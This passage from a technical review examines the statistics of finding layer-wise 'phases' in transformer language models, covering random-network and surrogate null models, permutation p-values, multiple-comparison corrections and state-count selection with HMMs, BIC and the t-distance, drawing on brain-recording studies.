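Running the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing tests many explanations of a set of phases at once, whereas leaving out a few extreme vectors tests one. Pandey and colleagues ran this test on the three phases they reported in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They based the phases on the cosine similarity between adjacent layers for 150 short prompts. Similarity was lowest in the first phase (encoding), highest in the second (elaboration) and in between in the third (output preparation). When they gave each network random weights and repeated the analysis, similarity stayed above 0.92 at every layer and the three phases disappeared. They concluded that the phases come from training.

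### Boundaries at fixed fractions of depth

The boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of depth are calculated from the number of layers $L$ as $\lfloor L/4 \rfloor$ and $\lfloor 3L/4 \rfloor$, rounded down. This gives layers 3 and 9 of 12 in GPT-2, 5 and 16 of 22 in TinyLlama, and 7 and 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Pandey and colleagues describe no procedure for estimating the boundaries from the similarity curves. Because the formulas depend only on $L$, they give the same proportions in every model, including one with no phases, yet the paper presents the consistent proportions across the three models as a finding.

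The middle window has the highest average similarity in all three models, and this could have come out differently. If the three averages fell in random order, the middle one would be highest one time in three in a given model, and one time in 27 in all three. The result is some evidence for a hump in the curve, but it is weakened because the three models share a basic design and are not independent trials. It is weaker still if Pandey and colleagues chose the windows after seeing the curves. The third phase also rests on very little data. GPT-2 has only 12 adjacent-layer similarities, two of which lie beyond the second boundary, and their range (0.60–0.70) touches the bottom of the middle range (0.70–0.85).

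Other measurements in the same study change at other depths. The trajectory turns most sharply at layers 2–5 in GPT-2 and 5–9 in Qwen2.5, a range that includes the first phase boundary in both models. Prompts on related subjects start to converge at about the midpoint of the network, in the middle of the elaboration phase. The caption of a figure on a different finding, the separation of two senses of an ambiguous word, attributes a ratio to "mock data", so it would be sensible to recompute the similarity curves from the released code before relying on them.

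### Why similarity was so high in the random network

Adjacent-layer similarity depends largely on how big each update is compared with the vector that receives it. If the update is perpendicular to the residual stream and $r$ times as long, then

$$\text{SIM} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}.$$

Random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost perpendicular, so this formula should describe an untrained network well. A similarity of 0.92 corresponds to an update 0.43 times as long as the stream, and a similarity of 0.45 to an update twice as long. On this reading, the control mainly shows that the random network's layers made small updates.

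The size of those updates depends on the scale of the random weights, which the analyst chooses. Pandey and colleagues used an initialization routine and do not report matching the scale of the trained weights. With a different scale, a random network could imitate part of the three-phase profile. Suppose every layer adds a random update of the same length, and the vector that enters the first layer is half as long as one update. After $\ell$ layers the stream's squared length is $0.25 + \ell$ in units of one squared update, so

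$$\text{SIM}(\ell) = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 + \ell}{1.25 + \ell}}.$$

Over 12 layers this gives similarities of 0.45, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.87, followed by a slow rise to 0.96. Similarity starts low and settles at a high level without any learning, which resembles the change from encoding to elaboration. However, only the first value is as low as GPT-2's first four, and the drop in the last quarter is missing, so that drop would need a different explanation.

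### A p-value from null networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) formalizes the comparison with random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

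The test begins with a statistic $T$ that is larger when the claimed structure is stronger. The analyst runs the whole pipeline on the trained network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$, then builds $B$ null networks and runs the same pipeline on each one, including any step that fits boundaries. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $\#$ counts the null networks whose value is at least as large as the observed one. If the trained network were just another draw from the null, its value would be equally likely to hold any rank among the $B+1$ values, and it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. Adding one to the count includes the trained network among the draws, which keeps $p$ from ever reaching zero.

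With 19 null networks, $p$ cannot fall below $1/20 = 0.05$, however strong the trained network's phases are. It equals 0.05 when the trained network scores higher than all 19, and rises to 0.10 if one null network matches or exceeds its score. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 null networks.

Pandey and colleagues used one random network per architecture, so the smallest possible $p$ is 0.5. Their results summary gives $p < 0.001$ for most effects, but those tests treat the prompts as the sample, so they don't account for variation between random networks, which is what matters here. Running more random networks would have been practical, since extracting the activations for all three models took less than four hours on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, 19 random versions of each would take about three days.

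The result also depends on the statistic. One option is the average similarity in the middle window minus the larger of the two outer averages. The midpoints of the ranges reported for GPT-2 give $0.775 - 0.65 = 0.125$. In the random network every similarity lies between 0.92 and 1, so the statistic must be below 0.08, and the trained network scores higher. But a curve confined to such a narrow range cannot score high, even if it has three distinct levels.

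Another option is to measure the share of the curve's variation that three flat levels explain, which does not depend on the curve's range. Suppose the random network's similarity rises in a straight line from 0.92 to 0.97. The line has no phases, but three flat levels with boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of depth still explain 84% of its variation. The trained network would therefore have to exceed 84%. Pandey and colleagues report only the lower limit of 0.92 for the random network, which is too little for this comparison.

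*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also shows how much a depth profile can change with the baseline. It trains linear probes on each layer of BERT and of 100 randomly reinitialized copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained above the random copies. The other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token vectors and remains after they pass through random layers. If the probes had been compared only with random guessing, those layers would have seemed to compute information that they may not have computed.

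### What each null model preserves

A null model can rule out only explanations based on the properties it preserves. Full weight randomization, for example, preserves the architecture and the inputs, so these alone do not explain a pattern that is stronger in the trained network than in the randomized one. The table compares this null with several alternatives. The first five come from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, and Pandey and colleagues used the sixth.

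| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture, inputs | Everything learned | Does the pattern require training? |
| Random layers, trained token vectors | Architecture, inputs, token vectors | Learning in the layers | Is the pattern already in the token vectors? |
| One block of layers reinitialized | All layers before the block | Learning in the block | Does the pattern depend on those layers? |
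| Partly trained checkpoint | Architecture, early learning | Later learning | When does the pattern appear? |
| Rotated activations | Lengths and angles within a layer | Alignment with particular coordinates | Does the pattern depend on particular coordinates? |
| Shuffled layer order | The activations of each layer | Order and smoothness | Does layer order matter at all? |
| Smooth surrogate | Order, overall path, size of the noise | Abrupt changes | Are there boundaries beyond a gradual drift? |

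Reinitializing one block of layers is a more local test than replacing every weight. If we reinitialize layers 10 to 15, the activations before layer 10 stay exactly the same, so a boundary at layer 5 cannot move. But the layers after 15 receive inputs unlike those in training, so changes there may be poor evidence of what these layers normally do.

Partly trained checkpoints have weights of a more realistic size than a fresh initialization. They can also help distinguish between explanations by showing when each feature emerges. The massive activations in the Pythia models appear at around step 1,000 of training, so they cannot have caused a boundary already present at an earlier checkpoint. However, checkpoints from one run share a history, so 19 of them are not the independent draws that the p-value formula requires.

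### Rotated activations and CKA

Rotating the activations is cheap, because it needs no new network, but it cannot test blocks in a CKA heatmap. CKA depends on a layer's activations $X$ only through the table $XX^\top$, and a random rotation $Q$ leaves that table unchanged, because $QQ^\top = I$:

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top.$$

This holds even if every layer gets a different rotation. Each null heatmap is therefore identical to the original, so every $T_b$ equals $T_{\text{obs}}$ and $p = (1+B)/(B+1) = 1$. The test gives $p = 1$ whether the blocks reflect real phases, a few extreme inputs or a smooth drift.

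Rotation is also a poor control for the cosine similarity between adjacent layers. Applying the same rotation to every layer leaves the similarities unchanged, while applying a different rotation to each layer destroys the relation between neighbours. In GPT-2, using different rotations brings the similarities to within a few hundredths of zero, so almost any real network would look unusual by comparison. Rotation does help test claims about particular coordinates of the vector, such as the claim that a massive value always appears in the same few entries.

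### Shuffled layers and smooth surrogates

Shuffling the layers destroys both the stages and the smoothness that any residual network has. Suppose a feature rises steadily by one unit per layer, from 1 at the first layer to 12 at the last. Fitting a separate average to each of three runs of four layers leaves about 10% of the variation unexplained, and no other division into three groups does as well. A shuffled sequence can match this fit only if its three runs of four contain the values 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, in any order, which happens in one shuffle out of 5,775. With enough shuffles, $p$ would therefore fall to about 0.0002 even though the trajectory has no stages.

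Pandey and colleagues shuffled the layers once. They report that this removed the ordered rise in two other measures, but they give no result for adjacent-layer similarity. They also state that the three phases persist when they draw the trajectories with three projection methods. Changing the projection cannot test the phases, because they computed the similarities from the full vectors, which the projection does not affect.

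A surrogate that keeps the trajectory's smoothness would be a harder null to beat. To build one, the analyst can fit a smooth curve to the trajectory, such as a low-order polynomial in depth for each main direction. The analyst then flips the signs of the residuals at random, adds them back to the curve and runs the whole pipeline on the result. For the drifting feature, the surrogates also drift, so three flat levels fit them about as well as they fit the original, and $p$ is not small. If a trajectory had real corners, three levels would fit it better than they fit its surrogates. The analyst could also simulate surrogates from a single law of motion, such as the one Song and colleagues fitted.

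The analyst has to choose how flexible to make the smooth curve. A stiff curve cannot follow gentle bends, so the test may count those bends as boundaries. A very flexible curve follows real corners too, so the test misses them. This is a serious problem in a network with only 12 layers, so results for several degrees of flexibility would be more convincing than results for one. Pandey and colleagues report no control of this kind, and their random network is no substitute because it rules out only drifts that arise without training.

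### Interpretability scores on random transformers

Some accounts define stages by what the features in each layer seem to mean. Researchers often extract such features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a long list of values called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one recognizable concept. Latents are too numerous to inspect by hand, so another language model usually explains each one, and a second step scores the explanation.

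In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time.

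They did this for the trained model and three random versions. The first had the model's weights from before training. For the second, they redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix. The third was the same as the second, except that it kept the trained token vectors. As another control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

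The study sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from texts that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other examples had activated the latent. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in smaller models.

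The random versions were untrained but received consistent input, which the control lacked despite its trained weights. The scores therefore depended much more on the input than on learning. This is plausibly because a random layer still preserves information about which token it received, and a latent that responds to a single word is very easy to explain.

Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and this measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. The spread increased with depth in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features, but stayed low in every layer of the random models. Comparison with random networks can therefore support an account in which features grow more abstract with depth, but not one based on explanation scores. The growth may still be gradual,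 so this result doesn't establish any boundary between phases.

On several measures, the versions with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more than those with the original starting weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because the redrawn weights were as large as the trained ones. A control built from a standard initialization, like that of Pandey and colleagues, may therefore exaggerate the difference that training makes.

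### Searching for the best boundary

Fixed boundaries have one statistical advantage: the analyst tests only one division of the network. An analyst who searches for the best boundary has to account for the search. A 28-layer model has 28 adjacent-layer similarities and 27 places to divide them in two. If each place had an independent 5% chance of passing a test when there is no boundary, the chance of at least one passing would be $1 - 0.95^{27}$, or 75%. Neighbouring positions are correlated, so the true rate is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. A search for two boundaries has 351 possible pairs to consider.

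Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, face this problem when they look for the layer where a model starts to connect a payoff incentive with its choice in a two-player game. At each layer, they measured the angle between a direction that tracks the incentive and one that tracks the choice, and compared it with the angles from 200 shuffles of the game labels. In three models, the angle fell below the shuffled range only in later layers, from layer 56 in two versions of Qwen2.5-72B and from layer 37 in Llama 3.1 70B. Each model has 80 layers, and each layer was tested separately at an unadjusted 5% level, so about four would pass by chance. Because adjacent layers are correlated, these would tend to occur in runs, which look like an onset. Ferraz and colleagues call the onsets exploratory. In a steering experiment, the real direction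 had a larger effect than each of three permuted ones in both Qwen models. Three null draws cannot give a $p$ below 0.25, and they do not treat this comparison as a formal test.

The remedy is to search the null networks in the same way. The analyst scores every possible boundary in each null network, keeps the largest score, and compares the trained network's largest score with these maxima. Suppose that without a boundary the scores at the 27 positions are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. At any one position, 5% of scores exceed 1.64. The largest of the 27 scores is typically 1.95, and it exceeds about 2.9 only 5% of the time, so a boundary found by searching all 27 positions would have to score about 2.9 to be significant at the 5% level.

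*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applied this correction to comparisons between models. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their maximum is higher even if the models share nothing. In simulations with unrelated layers, the maximum CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Correcting each pair separately before taking the maximum still inflated the result, because the maximum comes from whichever pair exceeds its own correction by the most.

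To correct the maximum itself, they shuffled the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and recorded the new maximum. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the correlation between neighbours. They then rescaled the observed maximum $s$ as

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right),$$

where $\tau$ is roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 images and captions. Before calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance ranking was 0.86, and afterwards it was 0.45. For a measure that compares only which inputs are nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that more capable models come to agree about which inputs are neighbours, with little evidence that they agree about the overall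 geometry.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, later showed that the calibration can itself reverse a trend. When the inputs of one model are in random order, the expected CKA of two layers is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_A\,\text{PR}_B}}{m - 1},$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs and the participation ratio, PR, is roughly the number of directions over which a layer's activations spread. With 1,024 inputs, two layers that each spread over 100 directions have a chance level of about 0.1, while two layers that each use only one have a chance level of 0.001. The shuffled maximum tends to follow the pair with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair with the highest observed similarity.

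Suppose a small model has a maximum similarity of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large model has 0.45 and 0.25. Calibration gives 0.33 for the small model and 0.27 for the large one, so their order reverses. In the LLaMA-1 family, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when they calibrated CKA at the middle or last layer instead of searching for the maximum. They regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question.

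Neither study looked for stages, and their null, which shuffles the inputs, does not suit a search for them. It tests whether two sets of activations are related at all, but two layers of one network are always related because the later layer's residual stream contains the earlier one's. A search for stage boundaries should take its null maxima from random networks or smooth surrogates.

Chance levels can still vary with depth, particularly if the middle layers are compressed onto a few directions. A simple maximum then gives most weight to the depths where null scores are high or variable. The analyst can reduce this imbalance by subtracting the null mean at each position and dividing by the null spread before taking the maximum, in both the trained and null networks. If the analyst also used the data to choose the number of boundaries, the same selection procedure has to be repeated on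 every null network.

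## Choosing the number of stages when the true answer is known

Comparing a network with its null versions can show that a trajectory has structure worth explaining, but an analyst must still choose the number of stages. Nobody knows the right number for a trained language model, so researchers can test a rule for choosing it only on data whose stages they already know. The most thorough tests of this kind come from brain recordings.

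### A task with known boundaries

*Spatiotemporal analysis of event‐related fMRI to reveal cognitive states* (Fincham, Lee and Anderson, 2019) reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people learned and applied arithmetic rules in a brain scanner. On each trial, a person studied a rule, watched a stream of letters for five seconds, solved a problem with the rule, keyed in the answer, and watched letters again. The computer logged when each of these five phases started and ended, so their boundaries were known.

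The scanner measured activity at 47,315 locations in the brain every two seconds, and Fincham and colleagues reduced each scan to 20 principal components. The 1,286 trials lasted 28 seconds on average, so a typical trial was a path of about 14 points, close to the 13 points in a layer trajectory of GPT-2 Small.

They fitted a hidden semi-Markov model, which gives each state its own distribution of durations. An HMM assumes that durations are geometric, so the most likely stay in any state is a single step. That is a strange assumption for a phase that should last ten seconds or ten layers. Shappell, Caffo and colleagues (2019) compared the two models on brain data and found that the semi-Markov model estimated the time spent in each state more accurately.

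Fincham and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a skewed curve whose peak can lie at any duration. With measurements two seconds apart, the probability that state $i$ lasts $m$ measurements is

$$G(m; v_i, a_i) = \int_{2m-1}^{2m+1} \text{gamma}(t; v_i, a_i)\, dt,$$

where $v_i$ and $a_i$ set the shape and scale. The states follow one another in a fixed order, and the model skips a state if its duration comes out below one second. This suits stages arranged through depth better than an HMM whose states can recur.

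Each state also has a typical pattern of activity, given by a mean $\mu_{ik}$ for each of the 20 components. Suppose we divide a trial into $N$ states lasting $m_1, \dots, m_N$ measurements. If $f_{jk}$ is the value of component $k$ at measurement $j$, the probability of the division and the data together is

$$p(m_1, \dots, m_N, f) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} G(m_i; v_i, a_i) \prod_{j \in \text{state } i}\, \prod_{k=1}^{20} \text{Normal}(f_{jk}; \mu_{ik}, 1).$$

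The fitting procedure sums this over every possible division of the trial and adjusts the parameters to maximize the total. In the last product, we treat measurements as independent given the state, an assumption that turned out to matter a great deal.

### Choosing by held-out likelihood

To choose $N$, Fincham and colleagues fitted the model to 19 subjects and computed how probable it made the data of the remaining one:

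$$\text{LL}_s(N) = \log p\left(\text{data}_s \mid \hat\theta_{-s}(N)\right).$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-s}(N)$ is the set of parameters of an $N$-state model fitted without subject $s$. Each subject was left out in turn. In a study of networks, the held-out unit could be a prompt or a whole training seed.

Extra states will usually improve a model's fit to the 19 subjects used to train it, but they improve its prediction of the twentieth only if they capture something that subjects share. Fincham and colleagues accepted a larger model if it predicted a significant number of subjects better than the smaller models did. In their simulations, it had to do so for at least 16 of the 20 subjects, which would happen about 0.6% of the time if two models were equally good.

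By this rule, the best model of the real data had 12 states, although the task had five phases. The extra states aren't necessarily a mistake, since solving a problem may involve several mental steps. But the seven-state model located the known boundaries more accurately. Its typical error (the root-mean-square distance between each phase boundary and the matching state boundary) was 0.48 seconds, compared with 0.56 for the 12-state model and 0.59 for the six-state model.

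The five-state model did worse, even though there were five phases. It used two states for the final letter-watching phase, which left only two for the three middle phases. An analyst who supplies the correct number of phases can still get the wrong stages if one phase contains a large change within it.

Fincham and colleagues compared these errors with those from 10 million random placements of the boundaries. All the models with 5 to 13 states beat 99.9% of the random placements. Random placement is a lenient baseline, though, because random boundaries bunch together and leave long gaps. Twelve equal states in a 28.3-second trial would put a boundary every 2.36 seconds, and a phase boundary at an arbitrary point between two of them would have a typical error of 0.68 seconds. The 12-state model's error of 0.56 seconds is only a little better. With seven equal states, the typical error would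 be 1.17 seconds, so the seven-state model's error of 0.48 seconds is much stronger evidence.

The best evidence comes from individual trials. People took very different amounts of time to study a rule or solve a problem, and the six-state model followed these differences, which a fixed grid of boundaries could not do. When Fincham and colleagues plotted the model's estimates against the true durations of the three most variable phases, the best-fitting lines had slopes between 0.92 and 1.04.

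### Where the extra states came from

Nobody knew how many mental steps each phase of the real experiment involved, so its data could not show how many states were correct. Fincham and colleagues therefore generated data from models with six states and applied the same selection rule. They varied two features of the data that they suspected of producing extra states, and generated 50 datasets for each combination.

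| Noise in neighbouring measurements | Can a state change partway through a measurement? | Number of states selected |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Yes | 7 to 13 in every dataset, most often 8 |
| Correlated | No | More than 6 in 98% of datasets, most often 8 |
| Independent | Yes | Most often 6 (42% of datasets) |
| Independent | No | 6 in 98% of datasets |

Choosing the number of states by held-out likelihood gave the correct number almost every time when the data met the model's assumptions. With correlated noise, it almost always gave too many. Cross-validation guards against fitting quirks of the 19 training subjects, but every subject's noise was correlated in the same way, so extra states that fit the correlation also raised the likelihood of the twentieth subject's data.

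Some of the extra states were splits, in which two estimated states covered one true state and each partly resembled its neighbour. The others were bridges, usually one measurement long, that blended the states on either side. Both kinds produced adjacent states with correlated activity patterns, and Fincham and colleagues recommend treating such correlations as a warning sign. In an earlier study, members of the group had used a four-state model even though held-out likelihood favoured five states, because two of the five were correlated.

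Layer trajectories are likely to have this problem in a worse form. In the brain data, neighbouring measurements had a correlation of 0.77, which fell to 0.08 for measurements three steps apart. In a residual stream, each layer adds to what is already there, so any deviation persists. If every layer adds independent noise of equal size, the accumulated noise after layers $\ell$ and $\ell + n$ has a correlation of

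$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{\ell + n}}.$$

The residual stream is a running sum of layer updates $\Delta_\ell$, so its values at nearby layers are correlated even when the updates are independent. If the updates also have equal variance and the sum starts at zero, the correlation is $\sqrt{6/7} \approx 0.93$ between layers 6 and 7 and $\sqrt{6/9} \approx 0.82$ between layers 6 and 9. An HMM or semi-Markov model that treats the layers as independent within each state will therefore tend to find too many stages, and holding out prompts will not correct this. One remedy is to model the updates instead of the running sum, although stages in the updates need not match stages in the stream.

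### Noise, short states and long sequences

Fincham and colleagues also tested how accurately the method recovers states when it is given the correct number of them, using 100 random six-state experiments simulated at each of several noise levels. At a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.1, which seemed to match the real experiment, the estimated activity patterns had an average correlation of 0.98 with the true ones, and the estimated durations were off by about 8%. Recovery was fairly good above a ratio of 0.05 and got much worse towards 0.01.

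Accuracy was particularly poor when states lasted half a second on average, and it improved with duration until it levelled off at around 3.5 seconds, or just under two measurements. The method could still recover a half-second state if that state lasted longer in another version of the task, because the longer version revealed its activity pattern. If the same limits applied to layers, a phase that occupies a single layer would be near the limit of what the method can detect. The mixing phase is this short in some of the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough, since the slow response of blood flow probably contributed to the limit in the scanner.

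When Fincham and colleagues increased the true number of states from 2 to 18, the first and last states remained easy to recover because the ends of the trial fix their position, but the middle ones were recovered less accurately. In the middle of the longest sequences, the correlation with the true patterns fell to about 0.85 and duration errors rose to about 18%. The fitting procedure also got stuck in poor solutions more often. With many states, about 20% of fits from the standard starting point reached a solution that bore little relation to the truth. A comparison of a three-stage model with a ten-stage one should therefore start each fit from many different points, because otherwise the larger model may score worse only because of a bad starting point.

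All of these datasets contained discrete states. The simulations show that the method finds states that exist and how it miscounts them, but they don't show what it does with a trajectory without discrete states.

### BIC and the states of cortical neurons

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the held-out data with a penalty. For a model with $K$ adjustable parameters, fitted to $D$ observations with maximum log-likelihood $\text{LL}$,

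$$\text{BIC} = -2\,\text{LL} + K \ln D,$$

and the analyst chooses the model with the lowest value. BIC approximates how probable the data are under a model once we average over all its possible parameter values, and the approximation needs plenty of data. Its guarantee of finding the right number, given enough data, also requires the true model to be among the candidates. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) uses a penalty of $2K$ instead, which is smaller unless the dataset is tiny.

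Li and La Camera (2025), in *A sticky Poisson Hidden Markov Model for solving the problem of over-segmentation*, compared these criteria on recordings of rat neurons and on artificial data with known states. Their models describe each state by the firing rate of every neuron. Held-out likelihood kept rising or levelled off as they added states, rather than peaking at the right number. They explain that an HMM can use a surplus state as a noisy copy of an existing one and switch between the copies, which barely worsens its predictions. In one artificial dataset with 10 true states, a 12-state model recovered eight of them well and split each of the other two into two states. Its decoding was nearly as good as that of the 10-state model.

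BIC usually had a clear minimum. For example, 50 trials of 14 seconds from 20 neurons, divided into 50-millisecond bins, give $D = 14{,}000$. A model with $m$ states and $N$ neurons has $m(m-1) + mN$ parameters, so going from 10 states to 11 adds 40. BIC then favors the eleventh state only if it raises the log-likelihood by at least $20 \ln 14{,}000 \approx 191$, while AIC requires a rise of 40.

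Li and La Camera tested the criteria on 72 artificial datasets each for populations of 10 and 20 neurons. BIC generally found the true number of states with 20 neurons, but with 10 it gave too few when the true number was 20 or more. AIC and choosing the peak of the held-out likelihood both tended to give too many states. Choosing the point where the held-out curve bends most gave too few, often by a wide margin. The best rule based on held-out data was to choose the smallest model whose score was within the range of variation of the best one, and it came close to BIC.

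They also shifted each neuron's activity in time by a random amount, which destroys the shared transitions but keeps each neuron's firing rate. The likelihood and BIC curves kept the same general shape, although they gave poor estimates of the original numbers of states. A clear minimum in a BIC curve is therefore not evidence that the states are real.

Even after the number of states was chosen, ordinary HMMs often switched states far too quickly. States in these brain areas usually last between 300 milliseconds and a second, but the decoded sequences jumped back and forth much faster. Li and La Camera's sticky model prevents this by requiring each state to have at least a 0.8 probability of continuing into the next time bin. With 50-millisecond bins, each state then lasts at least $50/(1 - 0.8) = 250$ milliseconds on average.

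This requirement had a large effect on the number of states. For one recording, BIC selected eight states with an ordinary model, seven with a model that encouraged longer stays, and three with the sticky model. Li and La Camera consider the three-state description the only sensible one, and the plotted firing rates do seem steady during long stretches that the other models split into several states. But the sticky model failed to converge with more than three states on this recording, so BIC selected the largest model that converged. The number of states depended mostly on the minimum duration, which came from prior knowledge of the cortex. Researchers, including those who use BIC to count regimes in reasoning traces, have no comparable knowledge of how long a stage in a language model should last.

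### BIC on a steady drift

BIC's guarantee fails if the true model is not among the candidates. In the earlier example, a feature rises by one unit per layer, from 1 to 12, in a 12-layer network with no stage boundary.

An analyst who expects stages might fit constant segments. With normally distributed errors of unknown size, BIC depends on the residual sum of squares (RSS), and apart from a constant that is the same for every model it equals

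$$\text{BIC} = 12 \ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{12}\right) + (2K-1)\ln 12$$

for $K$ segments. The $2K - 1$ parameters are $K$ levels and $K - 1$ boundary positions. Equal segments again fit best, and they give these results:

| Segments | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | 32.2 |
| 2 | 35 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 15 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 12.5 |

BIC falls with each extra segment, so an analyst who tries up to four will report four stages. With six segments, each just a pair of layers, BIC falls further to 10.7. But a straight line fits the values exactly with two parameters, so its RSS is zero and its BIC is minus infinity.

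The line still has a much lower BIC than four segments when the data are noisy. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the line's RSS is typically about 2.5 and its BIC about −14, while four segments have an RSS of about 10 and a BIC of about 15. The analyst will only see this if the line is one of the models compared.

More data make the false stages look more convincing. Suppose 100 prompts all follow this drift, giving 1,200 observations. The improvement in fit from each extra segment grows in proportion to the number of prompts, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. The best number of segments is now 12, one for each layer, with a BIC of about −1,500. The line has a better BIC, about −1,650. Held-out likelihood also favors too many segments, because the held-out prompts drift too and more segments approximate the drift more closely.

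The candidates therefore have to include models of smooth change. The simplest is a straight line, but it would fit a gentle curve poorly, so the analyst should also try low-order polynomials or a law of motion such as the one Song and colleagues fitted. A model that combines a smooth trend with jumps is better still, because it allows for both gradual drift and a real boundary in the same network.

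A real boundary should usually remain when another stage is added, so another useful check is whether the boundaries stay in place as the number of segments changes. In the drift, fitting two segments put a boundary after layer 6, but fitting three removed it and put boundaries after layers 4 and 8. In the brain data, the models with six and seven states both had boundaries close to the four known ones.

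### The t-distance

Neuroscientists also use a criterion that doesn't involve a likelihood. Geerligs, van Gerven and Güçlü (2020) introduced it in *Detecting neural state transitions underlying event segmentation*, along with a method called greedy state boundary search. The search starts with the whole recording as one state and tries a boundary at every time point. For each candidate, it averages the activity on either side and measures how well the activity at each time point correlates with the average for its side. It keeps the best boundary and then looks for another, and it may shift earlier boundaries by one time point between steps.

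The search produces a division for every number of states $k$, and the t-distance selects one of them. It compares the correlations between pairs of time points in the same state with the correlations between pairs in consecutive states. We can write this comparison as a two-sample $t$ statistic,

$$t(k) = \frac{\bar r_{\text{same}} - \bar r_{\text{next}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{same}}/n_{\text{same}} + s^2_{\text{next}}/n_{\text{next}}}},$$

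where $\bar r$ is the mean correlation in each group, $s^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of pairs. The chosen $k$ is the one with the highest value. The t-distance assumes that activity is steady within a state and differs from the state that follows, though a later state may resemble an earlier one. The pairs overlap and are far from independent, so a large $t$ is useful for ranking divisions but says nothing about statistical significance.

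The t-distance also finds stages in data that drift steadily. Suppose the correlation between two of 12 layers falls by the same amount for each layer that separates them. Layers in the same block are closer together than layers in adjacent blocks, so $t$ is positive for any division. It equals 7.8 for two equal blocks, 6.9 for three and 6.2 for four. The t-distance can't select one stage, because it compares consecutive states, so an analyst would report two. BIC, by contrast, favored the largest number tested. Such a wide disagreement between two criteria is a reason to suspect that the data have no stages.

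The search can also make the t-distance indicate too many states. Geerligs, Gözükara and colleagues (2022), in *A partially nested cortical hierarchy of neural states underlies event segmentation*, noticed that the search sometimes found a strong transition only after several weaker ones, which made the t-distance jump at a high $k$. They changed the search so that it could place two boundaries at once and mark off a whole new state. The search keeps the boundaries it has already found as $k$ grows, so their stability is built in and the check from the previous section doesn't work for this method.

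A better test is to compare state boundaries with events outside the brain. Oetringer, Gözükara and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of event segmentation*, applied the improved search to 15 people watching *Forrest Gump* and tested whether state boundaries in brain areas that respond to places coincided with changes of location in the film. For comparison, they shuffled the order of the states 10,000 times, keeping their number and durations. This is stricter than placing boundaries at random, because the shuffled boundaries are spaced like the real ones.

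In one of these areas, the right parahippocampal place area, the alignment was significant even after correction for changes in images, sound and plot. But only 26% of the location changes coincided with a state boundary, and with 373 boundaries in about 3,100 time points, roughly 12% would coincide by chance. There were also only 231 location changes, so many of the boundaries must reflect something else. Agreement with an outside event therefore does not validate all of the boundaries.

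### Transformers trained on sequences with known states

Researchers can also train a transformer on data with known states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, a single-author preprint, does this with sequences from an HMM with four hidden states and six visible symbols. The first version appeared in May 2026, and a later revision replaced its experimental design and main results. The states change from one token to the next and can recur, so they are regimes rather than stages through depth, but the same tests would work for stages.

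The revised study trained two-layer transformers at three levels of difficulty, with five seeds per level. The hidden states followed the same transition probabilities at every level. In the easy setting, most states tended to produce their own symbols. In the hard setting, the symbols overlapped so much that they gave little information about the current state. All 15 networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible, within about 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) of the best predictor.

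To look for states, the study applied K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into $K$ groups around $K$ centers, to the residual stream after the second layer. It set $K$ to 4 and used the true states in part of the data to match each group with a hidden state. On new sequences it counted how often one group followed another, then compared the resulting transition matrix $\hat T$ with the true one, $T$:

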